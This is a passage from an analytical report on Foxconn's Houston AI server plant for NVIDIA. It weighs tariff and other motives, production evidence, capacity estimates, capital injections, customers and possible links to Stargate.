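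The April 2025 tariffs may explain when NVIDIA announced the plan, and perhaps the size of the headline figure, but they can't have started the work. Huang had said in a newspaper interview that March that NVIDIA could make several hundred billion dollars' worth of electronics in the United States over four years, and by mid-April the partners had already commissioned their factory space.

Foxconn's early property deals are weaker evidence against a tariff motive than they seem. The Fallbrook server rooms and the first Fairbanks building date from before Trump won the November 2024 election, which shows that Foxconn already wanted more server capacity in Houston. But its property purchases became public only after the vote, when manufacturers knew that Trump wanted broad tariffs. Negotiations for the first purchase could have begun earlier, so its date is little help in determining whether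 tariffs motivated it.

The exemption for computers is a more serious problem for the tariff explanation. Foxconn leased the Houston Avenue buildings two months after servers became exempt, and later registered its most expensive Houston fit-out there. If Foxconn had cared only about the duty then in force, it would have waited. But for most of 2025 it was reasonable to expect Section 232 tariffs on servers, and a company that expected them would have kept building.

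If Foxconn had wanted only to avoid the tariffs on Taiwan, it could have put all the new lines in Mexico, which would have been cheaper. It has long made servers in Ciudad Juárez, across the border from El Paso, and in October 2024 it said it was building the world's largest factory for GB200 superchips in Mexico. USMCA goods remained duty-free through every change of law described above.

But that route was less secure than it now looks. Trump threatened a 25 per cent tariff on Mexican goods in November 2024 and imposed it in March 2025, then exempted USMCA goods within days. The agreement was due for review in July 2026. Mexico is also one of the 16 economies in the factory-capacity investigation, although Stevenson (2026), in *List of Countries Hit By New Trump Tariffs*, reported no proposal against it so far. A plant in Texas gives Foxconn some protection if Mexico loses its exemption.

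Foxconn has not moved out of Mexico. *Foxconn scales AI server production in US and Mexico* (Tu, August 2026) reported growth in both countries and a target of more than 30 per cent growth in capital spending for the year. Foxconn seems to be adding capacity wherever it can and keeping a choice of routes. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (CCIA, 2026) reports that the number of processing units imported from Mexico was 9 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2019, although the value of the average unit had grown 3.5-fold. The number fell another 24 per cent in the year to August 2026. If customs counts a rack as one unit, a single NVL72 can replace dozens of ordinary servers, so the count could fall even as far more computing power crosses the border.

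The threat of tariffs probably led Foxconn to build the Houston plant larger or sooner than it otherwise would have, but the tariffs in force gave it little reason to build there.

### Demand, resilience and politics

Huang's stated reasons in April 2025 were growing demand, a stronger supply chain and resilience. Demand is the easiest to verify. The $143.2 billion in imports that Hsiao gives for half a year equals the price of about 35,800 racks, or nearly 200 a day, although the figure also includes ordinary computers. NVIDIA's full pledge would average $125 billion a year, less than half the annual rate of those imports. With a market of that size, Foxconn could fill new factories in Texas, Mexico and Taiwan at once, so demand explains why it expanded but not why it chose Houston.

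Resilience is a better reason to assemble in another country than to build a new plant. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped assembly in Taiwan, the Houston lines could keep running until they ran out of parts. GPUs would run out fairly soon, since chip packaging and memory still depended on Asia. The plant protects against a shortage of assembly lines, but not against the more dangerous shortages further up the supply chain.

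Assembly in Texas puts these two-ton, liquid-cooled racks close to American data centres. A truck can deliver one from Houston in a few days, and a faulty one can come back by road. Shorter transit also saves on financing, since at 8 per cent interest each day's delay on a $4 million rack costs about $880. Northern Mexico shares most of these advantages, but racks from there must go through border checks. Houston also offered a site where Foxconn already had staff, buildings and a strong electricity supply.

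Observers have also suggested a political motive. Press reports in early April 2025 linked Huang's promise of American investment, made around the time of a dinner at Trump's Florida club, to a decision not to restrict sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China. If there was a bargain, it failed at first. The government told NVIDIA on 9 April that it would need a licence for those sales, and on 14 April, the day of the pledge, that the requirement would last indefinitely. NVIDIA then expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. It could still have wanted goodwill in later disputes, including the one over who will qualify for a tariff offset.

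### What final assembly adds

Critics of plants like Houston object that final assembly accounts for little of a rack's value, and Foxconn's accounts support them. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after parts, factory labour and other production costs, has been around 6 per cent across the company. That would be $240,000 on a $4 million rack, and it may well be less on machines whose price is mostly NVIDIA chips. Factory wages, which gross margin excludes, would add only $8,000 on the earlier assumption of 200 hours of labour per rack.

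NVIDIA keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so the largest single share of a rack's value probably goes to this American designer wherever Foxconn assembles the rack. Moving assembly to Texas therefore changes the American share only slightly.

Even a rack with 95 per cent American value would not work without its foreign parts. According to the January proclamation, the United States fully manufactures about 10 per cent of the chips it needs.

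Defenders of the plant reply that assembly and testing bring suppliers and skills. Suppliers of boards, cables or cooling plates have a reason to locate near a customer that uses thousands of them, and technicians who find faults in a two-ton machine learn things that help in designing the next one. The best example so far is Wistron's Fort Worth plant, which moved production of the rack's most important board to Texas. But NVIDIA announced the Fort Worth and Houston plants on the same day as part of the same plan, so one did not attract the other.

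The critics are largely right about Houston if the makers of power shelves, switch trays and cooling parts, who aren't named in NVIDIA's pledge, stay in Taiwan. In the worked example, those parts come to $800,000 a rack, four times the value of Foxconn's own work. A tariff with a badly designed offset could even discourage these suppliers from moving, because a new American parts factory would have to import its own components and pay duty on them.

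Using tariffs to speed up the move to Texas also has a cost. CCIA, an industry lobby whose members include large buyers of servers, estimated that a 25 per cent tariff on chips and servers would act as a 15.6 per cent tax on building data centres and put about $900 billion of planned investment between 2027 and 2031 at risk. Its members would pay the tariff, so the estimate deserves some caution. But CCIA is right that when factories everywhere are short of parts, a tariff raises the price of imported racks well before Texas can replace them.

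## Production so far, capacity and customers

Foxconn was probably making some NVIDIA equipment in Houston by the spring of 2026. The public evidence does not show that mass production of racks has begun there.

### When production began

In October 2025 Reuters wrote that the Houston plant "produces AI servers for Nvidia", and TechInformed wrote that it "manufactures NVIDIA AI infrastructure systems". Both articles reported the same Foxconn statement, so they count as one source. Foxconn also said it would continue scaling up AI server production in Texas, Wisconsin and California, which suggests that some Texas lines were already running. Those lines may not have been making NVIDIA racks, because Apple began shipping Foxconn-built servers from Houston that same month, and "AI servers" covers many smaller machines besides the NVL72 rack.

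Foxconn was still designing its new 242,287-square-foot building that month, so the building is unlikely to have been in operation. Foxconn may have been making NVIDIA servers in an older building, or the present tense may have described the new plant's intended use.

NVIDIA's post of 1 July 2026 is weak evidence that the Houston plant was still unfinished. The post still referred to "new AI supercomputer manufacturing plants planned with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Dallas" after NVIDIA updated it on 5 August, two weeks after Wistron's plant had opened. Higher up in the same post, NVIDIA wrote that Wistron was "already producing" superchips. NVIDIA evidently added news at the top and left the older text alone, so its description of the Houston plant dates from 1 July at the latest and could be much older.

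An undated NVIDIA page on American manufacturing, whose latest news item is from 23 July 2026, has the same weakness. The page states that Wistron "is investing in Texas facilities", as if nothing had opened. It describes Foxconn's work on AI server systems in Houston as "including new production capacity in Texas". That wording fits a company adding to a production line it already has, but it fits a company with no line almost as well.

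Lee describes Wistron's plant as the first American mass-production site among NVIDIA's contract manufacturers, but that claim may not cover every product. Liao and Chen report in *Pegatron eyes 1Q26 production launch for Texas plant with Nvidia GB300 servers* that Pegatron, another Taiwanese contract manufacturer, planned to start mass production of GB300 or B300 servers in Texas in March 2026. If Pegatron kept to that date, Wistron was first only in a narrower sense, perhaps in making superchip boards, and Foxconn could also have started before July. If Pegatron was late, the claim may cover every product, in which case Foxconn's Houston plant had not started mass production before July and had missed most or all of the 12-to-15-month window.

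The robot projects are better evidence that the factory floor was active. In March 2026, a Foxconn engineer spoke of putting humanoid robots on a GB300 server line in Houston the following month, so the line either existed or was nearly complete. By September, Skild AI was testing its robot arms at the plant. Neither project required regular output for customers, since a manufacturer can run a line for months on trial units.

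On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA named seven partners that were opening factories and adding manufacturing jobs, including Wistron, TSMC and Amkor but not Foxconn. *英伟达联合供应链伙伴扩大美国制造* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, listed more than 500 jobs at Wistron, more than 3,000 planned at Corning and more than 400 at Lumentum, but gave no number for Foxconn. The omission does not prove that the Houston plant was idle, because the list included Amkor, whose plant was still unfinished. Still, a plant with several hundred people building NVIDIA racks would have been an obvious example to include. The forecast of 600 jobs covered Foxconn's whole expansion in Houston.

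Foxconn was probably assembling GB300 trays in Houston, at least in modest numbers, by July 2026, and it may also have been shipping complete racks. An opening date, a shipment figure or a customer's confirmation of delivery would be much stronger evidence than any of the descriptions above.

### The money put into Q-Edge

Foxconn put about $725 million into its subsidiary Q-Edge in the second half of 2026. It announced $188 million in late August and $537 million on 15 October, when another subsidiary, Foxconn Assembly Holding Corporation, acquired Q-Edge shares. Foxconn described the October payment only as a long-term investment. The market inferred the link to AI manufacturing, according to Newtalk's *鴻海砸逾173億元增資 擴美國AI製造* (2026).

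Q-Edge, founded in Houston in 2000, also spends money outside the city and on other companies' products. 三立新聞網's *斥資逾17.5億！鎖定AI液冷機櫃商機 鴻海收購加州廠房* reports that in August it agreed to buy a plant in Santa Clara, California, for about NT$1.758 billion, or roughly $55 million at the exchange rate in Newtalk's article. Q-Edge is also the tenant at 8718 Fairbanks, where The Real Deal reported the $71.9 million expansion for Apple's servers. If Q-Edge paid for both projects out of the August capital injection, about $600 million would remain, and Foxconn has not explained what that is for.

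Some of it may never go into buildings or machines. A contract manufacturer often has to pay for parts weeks before its customer pays for the finished product, and with AI racks the sums are very large. At Foxconn's gross margin of about 6 per cent, a rack that sells for $4 million costs roughly $3.76 million to make. The October injection would cover about 140 of them. Q-Edge could therefore use the entire $537 million to carry a few weeks of stock without adding a single production line. (It would need far less if customers supplied the GPUs themselves, which is a common arrangement.)

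Q-Edge received the money, but Foxconn Assembly leased 8118 Houston Avenue, the building most likely to be NVIDIA's, and registered the $150 million fit-out there. The injections are good evidence that Foxconn expects its American server business to grow, but poor evidence of the size of the NVIDIA lines.

### Capacity in Houston and worldwide

In its posts on American manufacturing, NVIDIA doesn't say how many trays or racks the Houston plant can make. Foxconn has given rack figures only for the whole company.

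Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said in November 2025 that the company could make 1,000 AI racks a week and that he expected the rate to rise in 2026, The American Bazaar reported. Liu was describing capacity, so actual shipments may have been lower. The figure may also include racks that don't use NVIDIA's designs.

Foxconn reported revenue of NT$3.02 trillion for the third quarter of 2026, up 46 per cent on the year before. Servers and networking equipment made up 54 per cent of that revenue. *鴻海Q3獲利創高、EPS達5.51元！營業利益率也改善 全年展望喊上修* (黃, 2026) reports that the company expected its AI rack shipments to grow by a "high double-digit" percentage in the fourth quarter compared with the third, and by a similar rate in 2027. Without a starting number of racks, these percentages cannot be converted into shipment totals.

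Foxconn's server and networking revenue, about $50 billion for the quarter, allows a rough check on Liu's figure. If all of it had come from racks at $3.5 million each, Foxconn would have sold around 14,400, or 1,100 a week. The true number could be well below that, because the revenue includes ordinary servers and network switches. It could also be higher, because a manufacturer may exclude customer-supplied GPUs from its revenue. A rate near 1,000 a week is plausible.

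Houston's share of this is unknown. If it were a tenth, or 100 racks a week, then with four days of testing per rack, Foxconn would have about 57 racks on test at any time, drawing 8 megawatts before cooling. A large factory with a strong electricity supply could support that, so 100 racks a week is possible, but nothing published supports that figure over 20 or 200.

Demand is unlikely to limit production in Houston. *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Foxconn wants half of the world market for AI servers and that its production was fully booked through 2028. Foxconn planned to focus its 2026 capital spending on AI production, with money for research and manufacturing "especially in the United States", according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai's 2026 capex to focus on AI expansion* (2026). The company told investors in August that it was expanding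 in Texas, Wisconsin, Ohio and California, and adding capacity for racks, liquid cooling and testing ahead of demand. Newtalk's account of this does not break down the spending by state. With its order books full, Foxconn's pace in Houston depends mostly on how fast it can equip, power and staff the lines, and on the supply of boards.

### The pledge measured in racks

On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA repeated its plan to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. Eight days earlier, according to NVIDIA, its board had reinstated Jensen Huang as president and chief executive after a period in which the finance chief ran the company.

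If the whole sum were for racks at an assumed $3.5 million each, it would cover about 143,000 of them, or nearly 690 a week for four years. NVIDIA's partners would need to build racks in the United States at more than two-thirds of the rate Liu gave for all of Foxconn's factories in 2025. At 140 kilowatts each, the finished racks would draw 20 gigawatts.

The supply of American boards is far below what 690 racks a week would require. Each rack has 36 superchips, so that rate would take about 107,000 superchips a month. Wistron's target for Fort Worth is only tens of thousands a month, for two generations of board combined. This limits how much of each rack is American, but not how many racks Foxconn and others can assemble in Texas, because they can import the remaining boards.

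The figure of 143,000 racks is only an upper limit. The $500 billion pledge is a maximum, and any chips, optical parts or other servers that NVIDIA counts towards it reduce the number of racks needed. Newer racks may also cost more. Houston is one of several plants, so even if NVIDIA reached the full sum, Foxconn's share of the racks could be small. At the assumed 100 racks a week, Houston would produce about $73 billion of racks in four years, or 15 per cent of the pledge.

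### From GB300 to Vera Rubin

Foxconn will start making equipment based on Vera Rubin in Houston if NVIDIA's December announcement holds. Foxconn is to be the first manufacturer of ready-equipped containers based on NVIDIA's DSX POD design. Yicai reported that customers could have one running within 14 days of delivery if their site was ready.

Each container holds seven Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, or 504 GPUs, along with network, cooling and electrical equipment, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода*. NVIDIA compares a two-week deployment with about six months for conventional installation. Both figures assume a prepared site. Customers must first arrange power and cooling, which can take much longer than either.

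Foxconn had shown the container at its technology day in November. DIGITIMES's *Foxconn extends AI strategy to data center system integration* (2026) described the work as building and testing the racks, power distribution and liquid cooling together in the factory. This would move Foxconn's Houston work closer to the finished data centre, but testing would need a lot of electricity. If a Vera Rubin rack draws 200 kilowatts, testing a container of seven would take 1.4 megawatts, so the 14 megawatts that could test 100 GB300 racks would be enough for only ten containers.

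The announcement does not show that the GB300 lines are switching to Vera Rubin. Foxconn could build Vera Rubin racks in Houston from the tray up, or bring in finished racks from Taiwan or Mexico and install them in containers there. The second option would be quicker to start and would require few of the skills needed for tray assembly. 三立新聞網 reported that Foxconn was due to deliver its new generation of AI racks in the fourth quarter of 2026, but did not link them to a site. Houston may well make both generations for most of 2027, because customers with GB300 data centres will still want matching trays and spares.

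### Who orders, owns and receives a rack

In most cases, NVIDIA designs the rack and sells the GPUs, and a cloud company buys the finished machine, even when it is described as an "AI server for Nvidia". The cloud company agrees a supply of GPUs with NVIDIA and orders racks from a contract manufacturer such as Foxconn, or from a server brand such as Dell, which may hire a contract manufacturer to assemble them. NVIDIA also buys some systems for its own use.

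The contract determines who owns the boards during assembly. If the manufacturer buys them, it owns them until it sells the rack. If the customer buys them and sends them to the factory, the manufacturer never owns the most expensive parts and earns a fee for its work. The rack may be delivered to a third company, because cloud companies often rent their buildings.

The data centre in Abilene, Texas, shows how many companies can be involved in one rack. It is the first large site of Stargate, the US data centre programme that OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX announced in January 2025.

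| Role | Company at Abilene |
|---|---|
| Designs the rack and supplies the GPUs | NVIDIA |
| Assembles the rack | Not established for individual racks |
| Buys the rack and runs it as a cloud service | Oracle |
| Develops the building | Crusoe |
| Uses the computing power | OpenAI |

A report that OpenAI "gets" a rack may therefore mean only that it rents time on one that Oracle owns.

Apple is the only confirmed brand-name customer in Houston, and its servers come from separate lines. Analysts and the trade press have named Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle as buyers of Foxconn's servers, but these companies may be supplied from Taiwan or Mexico instead of Houston, and some of the servers contain the cloud companies' own chips. Foxconn also buys NVIDIA racks itself. The American Bazaar reported that in November 2025 the company was building a 27-megawatt data centre in Taiwan with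 GB300 equipment.

### Links to Stargate

Stargate's backers said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, the same amount and period as NVIDIA's pledge. Stargate's figure is for spending on data centres, while NVIDIA's is for the value of goods produced. A Texas-built rack in a Stargate data centre could count towards both.

Oracle began delivering GB200 racks to Abilene in June 2025, two months after NVIDIA announced the Houston plant and about ten months before Foxconn planned to finish the fit-out at 8118 Houston Avenue. The first Abilene racks almost certainly came from somewhere else. Foxconn could have supplied later ones from Houston, which is a day's drive away. The short distance is a reason to expect such deliveries, but it doesn't confirm that any took place.

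Foxconn's clearest connection with Stargate is in Ohio. In 2025 SoftBank bought Foxconn's former electric vehicle factory in Lordstown, where the two companies planned to make data centre equipment. SoftBank was also developing a Stargate data centre in the town. Press reports sometimes describe the factory and the data centre as one project. If the Lordstown factory supplies Stargate, it could reduce the need for racks from Houston.

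In November 2025 OpenAI and Foxconn agreed to design future AI racks together and prepare to make them in the United States. Foxconn was to make cabling, power, cooling and network equipment, and OpenAI would be able to evaluate the systems early, with an option but no commitment to buy them. The agreement concerned future designs, so it is little evidence of who bought the GB300 trays that Foxconn was assembling in Houston in 2026.

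Stargate is a plausible but unconfirmed destination for Houston's racks. None of these three connections shows that a Houston-built rack is in a Stargate data centre. A delivery record with the factory's address would show that, as would a statement from Oracle or Foxconn about where particular racks were made.
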